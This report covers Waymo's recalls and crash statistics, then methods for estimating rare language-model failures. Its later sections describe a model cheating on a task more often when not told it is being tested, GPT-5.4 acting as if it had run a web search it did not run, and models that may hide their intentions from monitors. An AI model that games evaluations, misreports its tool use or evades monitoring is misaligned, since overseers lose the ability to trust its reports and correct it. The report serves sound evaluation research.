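Waymo finished updating the software by 29 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing all traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

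Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) gives the company's account of the two November recalls. Waymo attributes the closed-lane events to "unusual circumstances" and says they caused no collisions or injuries. In the case with the police officer, the car at first followed the officer's directions but had difficulty once it could no longer see the officer. A dataset that showed officers only in plain view would not contain this situation. Waymo does not say whether its data had such a gap.

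### Safer on average

The same fleet crashes much less often than human drivers. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a comparison covering about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

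Those figures imply about 64 Waymo crashes. If crashes occur independently, a count of 64 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49 to 82, so the reduction lies between about 60% and 76%. The true uncertainty is larger because this calculation treats the human rate as exact and the roads as perfectly matched.

Waymo's own analyses cover more miles. In June, Waymo (2026) compared 220 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same areas and found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault. By September, the total had reached 271 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, with larger differences for pedestrians and cyclists.

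*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Those severe enough to set off an airbag were 91% less frequent than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 76% to 98%. None of the 11 types showed a statistically significant increase.

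These results are strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers overall on the roads they use. They provide much less evidence about the situations in the recalls, because a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count. Waymo also uses human crash rates for surface streets as its benchmark, so the comparison does not cover freeways. Quartz (2026) reports a related objection from analysts, who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

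Even when an unusual situation does cause crashes, it can have almost no effect on the average, just as a rare condition barely changes a test score. Suppose the situation occurs on one mile in 10,000, and people crash in it no more often than usual, 4.06 times per million miles. Robotaxis crash in it 100 times as often as people, or 406 times per million miles. If their rate elsewhere is 1.28, their overall rate is

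0.9999 × 1.28 + 0.0001 × 406 ≈ 1.32

The fleet would crash 67% less often than human drivers instead of 68%. The situation would add about two crashes to the 64 over 50 million miles, far too few to stand out. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a particular kind of disaster would be compatible with a rate as high as one every 90 million miles.

Averages can also hide differences between places. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) treats Austin as an exception to the insurance institute's result.

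Human drivers also fail in unusual situations, which makes the recalls harder to judge. Before deciding to recall the school-bus software, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing does not give the rate. If it is high, the robotaxis might have been safer than people around buses even with the fault. There was a case for a recall either way, because Waymo could correct the same error in every car at once.

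### The heavy-tail argument

Waymo usually responds to a failure by correcting the behaviour behind it. How much this helps depends on how many different situations cause trouble. Call each event that the software handles badly a surprise, and suppose a fleet has ten surprises per million miles. They could come from a few fairly common kinds of situation or from thousands of rare ones:

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
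|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Total surprises per million miles | 10 | 10 |
| Reduction from fixing one kind | 10% | 0.01% |
| Kinds met in 100 million miles | All 10 | About 950 |
| Surprises per million miles after fixing every kind met | Almost none | About 9 |

The second fleet has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare situations together account for much of the total. A situation that occurs once per billion miles has about a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of occurring at least once in 100 million miles, so the fleet encounters about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Even if engineers fix all 950, they remove less than a tenth of the surprises.

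Good–Turing estimation, which predicts how much a sample has missed, gives the same answer from the fleet's records. Of the 1,000 or so surprises in those 100 million miles, about 905 would be the only one of their kind, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 90%. A company could calculate this from its incident logs, but it would first have to decide what counts as a kind. Construction zones and closed lanes could be one kind or two, and finer divisions make the tail look heavier.

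A real fleet probably meets both kinds of surprise, so early progress can be misleading. Suppose half of the ten surprises per million miles come from five common situations and half from 5,000 rare ones. If the fleet drives 100 million miles a year and engineers fix every situation it meets, the rate falls from 10 to about 4.5 in the first year, 4.1 in the second and 3.7 in the third. Someone who extrapolated from the first year would expect the problem to disappear soon.

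In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan makes the argument informally, using the rolling roadblock that a Waymo car tried to overtake. In this police manoeuvre, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan had never heard of one before moving to California, but worked out at once that it was wise to stay behind. No ordinary traffic rule covers the situation. Hogan argues that driving is partly social and has endless variations, such as a person who isn't a police officer waving a car through a red light. Hogan expects companies to meet and solve these one at a time.

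The arithmetic assumes that each fix covers only one kind of situation, but some fixes cover more. Waymo's construction-zone update makes a car slow down whenever it detects that it may be in such a zone. If one cautious rule like this handled 1,000 of the 10,000 rare situations, it would remove 10% of the surprises, slightly more than a year of individual fixes would. Too much caution is also risky, because a car that stops unnecessarily on a freeway is a hazard.

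A company can also avoid whole groups of situations by narrowing the operational design domain. Keeping its cars off freeways avoids every unexpected freeway situation, including those nobody has encountered yet. Austin's school district asked for a similar limit when it told Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school, and NHTSA asked the company whether it had complied. Such limits reduce the service available to passengers, and they work only if the company can predict when the conditions it wants to avoid will arise.

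More driving also helps. In a billion miles, the second fleet would encounter about 63% of its rare situations. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, which would speed this up, but a car would still have to encounter each situation on a public road before engineers could respond.

Waymo's recalls only partly fit the heavy-tail argument. Gates, floods and hidden police officers are very different problems, as the argument predicts. But cars kept passing school buses and entering closed lanes after Waymo updated the software, so those situations are common enough to recur. The difficulty in those cases is making a fix work, which the table assumes will happen. Recalls are also a biased sample of surprises, because only failures that are serious or visible enough lead to them.

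### How simulators generate rare scenes

If engineers could generate rare situations, they would not have to wait for cars to encounter them on the road. Older simulators reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions and let the car take a somewhat different path through it. The simulated images degrade when the new path is too far from the original, because the cameras never recorded the view from there. A generative world model instead produces new sensor readings based on patterns it has learned from video.

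In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo then trained it further to produce readings for its sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

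Engineers control the scenes in three ways:

- **Driving actions:** they change what the car does and see how the scene would have unfolded, for example if it had gone ahead instead of yielding.
- **Layout:** they move other road users, alter the road or change the traffic signals.
- **Language:** they describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded there.

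*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a similar model in more detail. Nvidia, the chip company, released it in June with code and weights that other developers can use. It works in a loop with a driving model and a separate simulator called AlpaSim:

1. The driving model chooses an action, such as braking.
2. AlpaSim updates the positions of the car and everything around it.
3. The system draws those positions as a simple diagram, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles.
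4. OmniDreams turns the diagram into realistic camera images, guided by a text description and its memory of recent frames.
5. The driving model receives the images and chooses its next action.

The loop matters because a driving error changes what happens next. If a car drifts towards a row of cones, the following images must show the cones getting closer. The single-camera version produces 68 frames a second on one high-end Nvidia processor, which is fast enough to do this in real time.

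Nvidia trained OmniDreams on about 21,500 hours of recorded driving from 15 countries, starting from Cosmos, its general video model. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 650,000 miles. A random collection of that size would have a roughly even chance of missing a situation that occurs once in a million miles. Nvidia's engineers instead searched the recordings for rare weather, construction zones and complicated traffic, and gave these more weight in training. They also held back 5,000 clips for testing and balanced them across categories such as snow, railway crossings and accident scenes, rather than keeping the proportions of ordinary driving.

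Some of the filtering could work against this effort. Nvidia discarded clips whose automatic object labels were highly uncertain, and unusual objects are probably harder to label. The discarded clips may therefore include some of the strangest scenes, much as quality filters for web text can remove unusual but useful pages. The report does not show whether this happened.

### Convincing pictures, wrong physics

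A generated flood can look realistic but have the wrong physical effects. Video shows the water's surface but seldom records its depth or the point at which a car would lose its grip. In OmniDreams, the text description changes a scene's appearance but not its geometry, while AlpaSim handles the movement. If engineers request a flooded or snowy street, the driving model therefore sees one, but the simulated car still moves as if the road were dry unless they change its movement separately.

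Braking shows how much this could matter. The distance a car needs to stop, once its brakes are on, is approximately

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the grip between tyres and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 miles per hour, or 17.9 metres per second, a car needs about 23 metres on dry asphalt (*μ* = 0.7) and about 82 metres on packed snow (*μ* = 0.2). If the images show snow but the simulator keeps the dry value, the car stops 58 metres too early. Driving software could pass every test in that simulated snow and crash in real snow.

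Generated lidar readings can be wrong too. Calm water reflects much of a laser pulse away from the car, so a flooded road can leave a hole in the lidar data or produce false points from reflections. Waymo's model learned about many rare scenes from ordinary video, which contains no lidar. If the company's own cars recorded few floods, the model has to extrapolate the lidar readings for a flood, as an AI weather model extrapolates to storms stronger than those in its data. Software trained on these readings might learn to react to quirks of the generator that don't occur in real floods.

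Waymo says converting dashcam footage gives the most realistic and factual simulations, because they start from real events. Using real footage should keep the layout and appearance close to reality, but the model still generates the lidar readings.

Other road users also have to behave realistically. In OmniDreams, other vehicles can follow fixed paths taken from real recordings. That works for a car that drives past, but a police car in a rolling roadblock moves to block anyone who tries to get by. If its path were fixed, the robotaxi could get past it.

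### Scenes nobody thought to request

A generator that works from requests produces only the scenes that engineers think to ask for. Elephants and tornadoes are easy to imagine, but few people would think to request a police officer who disappears from view halfway through directing traffic, or a school bus that the driving software wrongly thinks its own car is blocking. The street scene with the school bus is ordinary, and the unusual part is the software's mistake.

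The San Antonio incident shows how specific a request may need to be. Waymo had published a simulated flood two months before its car drove into a real one, but the simulated scene was a suburban cul-de-sac, and the recall concerned faster roads. Waymo has not said which flood scenes it used in training or testing before April, so the incident does not show that the simulator failed. The later recalls do not show this either, because nobody outside the company knows how many other failures simulation prevented.

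Layout controls partly answer this objection. Engineers can take one recorded near miss and vary the speed, the position of the cones or when a truck hides the officer, which could uncover failures they had not predicted. Dashcam videos can also supply events that no engineer imagined, provided someone filmed them. A computer could search the variations for ones that make the car fail, as researchers searched for small changes that would make a hurricane worse.

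### Does practice in simulation help on real roads?

Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds and masters complex situations there before meeting them on public roads. The announcement of the World Model supports this with example videos but gives no measurements of how closely the scenes match reality or how much they improve real driving. The number of virtual miles is weak evidence by itself, because engineers choose the scenes and can repeat the same ones many times.

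Nvidia does report a measured result, but for a different use of its model. It turned OmniDreams into a driving model and compared it with Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model about five times as large, on its own driving dataset. The OmniDreams version had a collision rate of 4.2%, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo. Most of the difference was in collisions at the rear of the car (3.0% compared with 5.3%), while frontal collisions were nearly the same (0.9% compared with 1.0%). The results, which Nvidia calls preliminary, suggest that learning to generate driving scenes teaches a model something useful about driving. The comparison did not test whether generated rare scenes are accurate or whether practising in them prevents real failures.

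To measure whether generated scenes help driving software handle real floods and lane closures, a company could train two copies of the software, one with generated examples of those situations and one without, and test both on real recordings kept out of training. If the copy trained with the generated examples did better, the scenes would have improved how it handles real conditions.

Waymo could also check the simulation without any training, by generating a copy of the flooded road in San Antonio and running the software version that the car was using in April. If the simulation is accurate, the car should slow down and drive into the water.

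## Testing language models for behaviour too rare to sample

Like testers of robotaxis, testers of language models worry about failures that may be too rare to appear before release. Suppose a model misbehaves on one query in a million. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, testers need about three million random queries for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If users send a billion queries a day, the model will misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

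Most test sets contain only hundreds or thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A set of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries.

Repeating the same query can also give different results, because language models usually pick each word at random from the likely ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it picked words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

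Some of that rise could come from the judge, another model that labels the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests will have at least one false hit after 10,000 answers each. The real error rate was probably lower, at least for Olmo-3-7B, since the judge flagged none of its answers to 82% of the requests.

Developers can use Good–Turing estimation to gauge how much misbehaviour of unseen kinds remains, but they often want the rate of one particular behaviour. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate that rate with fewer samples.

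### Bounds on the rate

The simplest approach is to sample answers and calculate how high the true rate could be. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply a standard method from 1934, the Clopper–Pearson interval. If a tester finds *x* harmful answers in *n* independent samples, the upper bound is the rate *p* at which *x* or fewer would appear with probability only *α*/2:

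Σ (from *k* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = *α*/2

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* samples, and *α* is 0.05 for a 95% interval. If the tester finds no harmful answers, the formula reduces to

*p* = 1 − (*α*/2)^(1/*n*) ≈ 3.7/*n*

This bound is a little higher than the rule of three gives, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3.7 million samples with no harmful answer.

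The method works on any model and assumes only that the samples are independent and the judge is right, but it needs many samples. Nazeri and colleagues tested single requests on Phi-4 and Llama-3.2-3B with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, which by the formula was enough for only about 11 to 95 answers. They found no harmful answers, and the upper bounds on the rate of harmful answers ranged from 3.8% to 28%.

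A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A computer can search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the true rate of harmful answers, because it leaves out any that the search missed.

For one request to Llama-3.2-3B, the lower bound on the rate of harmful answers was about 4 in 10 million, and the upper bound was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times higher. The true rate could lie anywhere between them. A lower bound above zero proves that the model can fail on that request, but a very small one is no evidence of safety. In most of the tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any word on a short list, so the bounds are guaranteed for the rate of those words rather than the rate of harm.

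### Sampling from an altered model

In importance sampling, testers draw answers from a source in which the rare event is common, then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues altered each model so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from the altered version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one:

estimated rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

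Here *k* is the number of answers, *p* and *q* are the probabilities of an answer under the original and altered models, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered one gives a harmful answer half the time. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model, it gets a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimate is (250/5,000)/500, or the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answers.

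The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues can guarantee this by blending the two models' probabilities, but the sample can still miss a type of answer that the altered model seldom gives. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers are insults and half are dangerous advice, and the altered model produces almost only insults. A sample of 500 will probably contain no dangerous advice, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, and researchers will not be able to detect the error from the sample.

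Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 weighted answers with estimates from 10,000 direct ones, leaving out requests that drew no harmful direct answer. The two estimates agreed for most of the remaining requests. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. They also measured how often two models made things up or flattered the user in response to harmless but leading questions. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

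These checks can't confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 directly sampled answers will usually contain no example of the behaviour. One of the group's estimates, for a single request to Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm this way in practice. The method also requires access to the model's weights. The group tested it only on single exchanges with open models that don't reason at length before answering.

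*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that does not require an altered model. It starts with a generated text, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours unusual texts, repeats this many times, and weights the results to correct for this preference. The paper demonstrates the method by estimating how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. This example shows how the method works but gives little evidence of its accuracy on harmful behaviour in large models.

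### Splitting a rare event into steps

If a rare event has milder versions that happen more often, testers can estimate its probability in stages. An answer of 20,000 tokens, for example, must first pass 10,000. If each stage includes all the later ones, then

P(event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(last stage | stage before it)

where P(stage 2 | stage 1) is the probability of reaching stage 2 after reaching stage 1. Here is an invented example with six stages, each with a probability of 0.1:

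| Stage | Answer length reached, in tokens | Share of the previous group | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The tester runs 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that give the longest answers. The tester then makes small random changes to these 100 prompts, accepting a change only if the answer is still long enough for that stage. After 900 new tests, the tester again has 1,000 results and repeats the process. Six stages take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 tests instead of millions. The results are less precise than those from 5,500 independent tests, because many of the prompts are variations of one another.

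*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a tool built on this idea. It uses only prompts and answers, so it also works on closed models. The researchers tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long answers. They also tested the open models for endless repetition. These faults waste computing power but do not produce dangerous content.

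For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, each of three stages had a probability of 0.1, and 33.5% of the last group reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 prompt in 3,000, from 3,700 tests. For GPT-5.4 on its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly every case where GPT-5.4 reached the limit, its hidden reasoning used all the tokens, so the user would have seen no answer.

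Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four cases. Each time, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered. The smallest probability in their main results is about 2 in 10,000, so the six-stage example goes well beyond what they tested.

Splitting needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. If a model leaks a password only when a prompt contains one exact phrase, no partial leak will guide the tester towards that phrase. Splitting can also miss a second route to the same failure if none of the prompts it keeps early on lead to it.

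### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that do not occur in the test. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives the bad answer, which can be above zero even if every sampled answer is harmless. They then estimate how high this probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that

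−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

and chooses *C* and *k* to fit the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. In practice, it means that −ln *Q* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the level is 0.01% for one query in 100 and 0.1% for one in 1,000, then *k* is about 0.125 and the forecasts are:

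| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Risk can also build up without any single bad query. If the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

where *pᵢ* is the failure probability for query *i*. With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, this comes to 63%.

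The group tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. The method forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

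Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same dangerous answer. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key term, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling can give better probabilities for such forecasts. They used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and report that the predictions were reliable.

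The forecast assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. It also depends on only ten scores, so a different sample can give a quite different forecast. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Like splitting, this method would miss a failure set off by one rare phrase, because the ten worst ordinary queries carry no information about it.

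### A precise answer for the wrong prompts

Each estimate so far applies to a particular request or set of prompts, and may be wrong for another. If prompts of type *i* make up a share *wᵢ* of all prompts and the model fails on a fraction *rᵢ* of them, then

overall rate = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*

Suppose that one real prompt in 10,000 is adversarial, meaning that someone wrote it to make the model fail, and a developer compares two models:

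| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on adversarial prompts | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failures on ordinary prompts | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| Failures in real use | 0.0011% | 0.00205% |

The new model fails nearly twice as often as the old one in real use, but a test made up only of adversarial prompts would show it failing half as often. Running more adversarial prompts would reduce the random error in that result without correcting the bias.

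Small differences in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A typical rewording would have a smaller effect, but the result still shows that testing one version of a question is a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask it in their own words.

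RARETRAP's results depend just as heavily on the prompts. The tool generates 40-token prompts from a chosen model's vocabulary, and few users would type anything like them. When Eshra and colleagues tested Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 with prompts from its own vocabulary, 54.5% led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens. With prompts from a small Qwen model's vocabulary, 0.93% did. They say the results can be used to compare models on the same prompts but not to estimate how often the fault occurs in use.

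### Simulating a deployment

The obvious remedy is to test on what people actually ask. OpenAI does this by replaying old conversations with a new model, as described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that point.
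2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real conversations and compare.

The group analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving users about tool use. It finalised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

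Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well overall. But the simulation beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

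OpenAI also has a test set of real prompts that made earlier models fail. For harmful content, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases with a change that large, compared with 7 for the older test set. Three of the older set's six misses were for extremist content, where none of the tested models failed, so the set could not predict a direction. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rise, but only to 1.3.

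The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the group had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, which removed any difference in the prompts. Most of the error remained, so the main cause was a difference between the simulation software and the real product. The group calculates that without such differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough if the model's tools work differently in the test.

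Such testing is hardest for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls on a single task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%. Without these resources, the imitation scored 11.6%.

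The method still misses rare behaviour. The check for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations covered about 700,000 replies. The researchers assumed they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, which gives a detection limit of about 1 in 35,000 replies. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur more than 28,000 times a day. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

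Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in importance sampling. They note that this would not help if a new model has abilities that nobody used in the old conversations.

The sample is also unrepresentative because it leaves out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and users who have not agreed to share their data. If people save their riskiest questions for Temporary Chats, a larger sample drawn the same way would still miss those questions.

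Outside researchers have no access to these conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. With it, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions of which of two models would misbehave more were correct about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to base a release decision on.

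### When a model recognises a test

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model can recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the traditional tests were recognisable from obvious features such as exam-style questions. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

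If behaviour depends on this recognition, the test measures the wrong mixture. Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it takes a situation for a test and 1% of the time otherwise, and that it takes 99% of tests and 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Then

rate in the test = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

rate in use = 0.054 × 0.1% + 0.946 × 1% ≈ 0.95%

The test understates the problem almost ninefold, a sampling bias that more tests would not reduce.

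Some recent models seem to behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut the figure to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figure fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

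Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI compared how six models working as agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was measuring changed their scores substantially. Correct and false descriptions moved the scores in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that a model's guess about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognises the test. A developer therefore can't assume that models will behave worse in real use than in tests, or apply one standard correction to test results.

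When Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, it checked whether recognising a test affected what the model did. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the measured rates.

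All these methods also need a judge, human or automated, to recognise the behaviour when it occurs. A judge that misses half the cases roughly halves the estimate, even if the prompts are well chosen. OpenAI's graders look for deception partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

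## Measuring data coverage and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Besides testing how often a finished model fails, safety engineers want to find gaps in the data before training and detect when a deployed model meets something its data lacked. They propose first writing a specification for the data, then measuring what a dataset covers, and finally monitoring the deployed model. Most experiments so far have used models that classify images or control machines, so they are indirect evidence about generative models.

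### Specifying data by scenario

Machine-learning developers usually gather data from as many sources as they can, and much of it was collected for other purposes. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, warns that this does not ensure the data cover the operational design domain. Learning theory guarantees accuracy only on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If a deployed system operates mostly in a poorly covered region, there is no limit on how large or serious its errors can be.

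The National Academies describe an alternative that begins with the design domain. Engineers divide the domain into scenarios, such as merging onto an expressway or turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and vary the weather, parked vehicles and people in each one. They then carry out a hazard analysis of each scenario. A learned component has training examples in place of the written specification that ordinary software has, so engineers have to state how many examples each component needs for each scenario and how those examples should vary.

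Engineers can estimate how many examples of a rare condition a model needs from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. Suppose a detector misses 8% of pedestrians at snowy crossings after 1,000 examples and 4% after 8,000. If the error keeps halving with each eightfold increase, reaching 1% will take 512,000 examples. If only one frame in 10,000 from ordinary driving shows a snowy crossing, a car would have to record about five billion frames to collect that many. Engineers can instead send cars to snowy places, simulate the scenes, or accept a higher error rate and design the rest of the system to compensate for it.

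*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a similar process for urban driving data: derive the scenarios to capture, analyse existing datasets, work out the design domain the scenarios imply, then identify what is missing and plan how to collect it. The specification includes the sensors because they determine which parts of the surroundings the data can show. Data recorded from passenger cars may transfer poorly to a vehicle with cameras at a different height.

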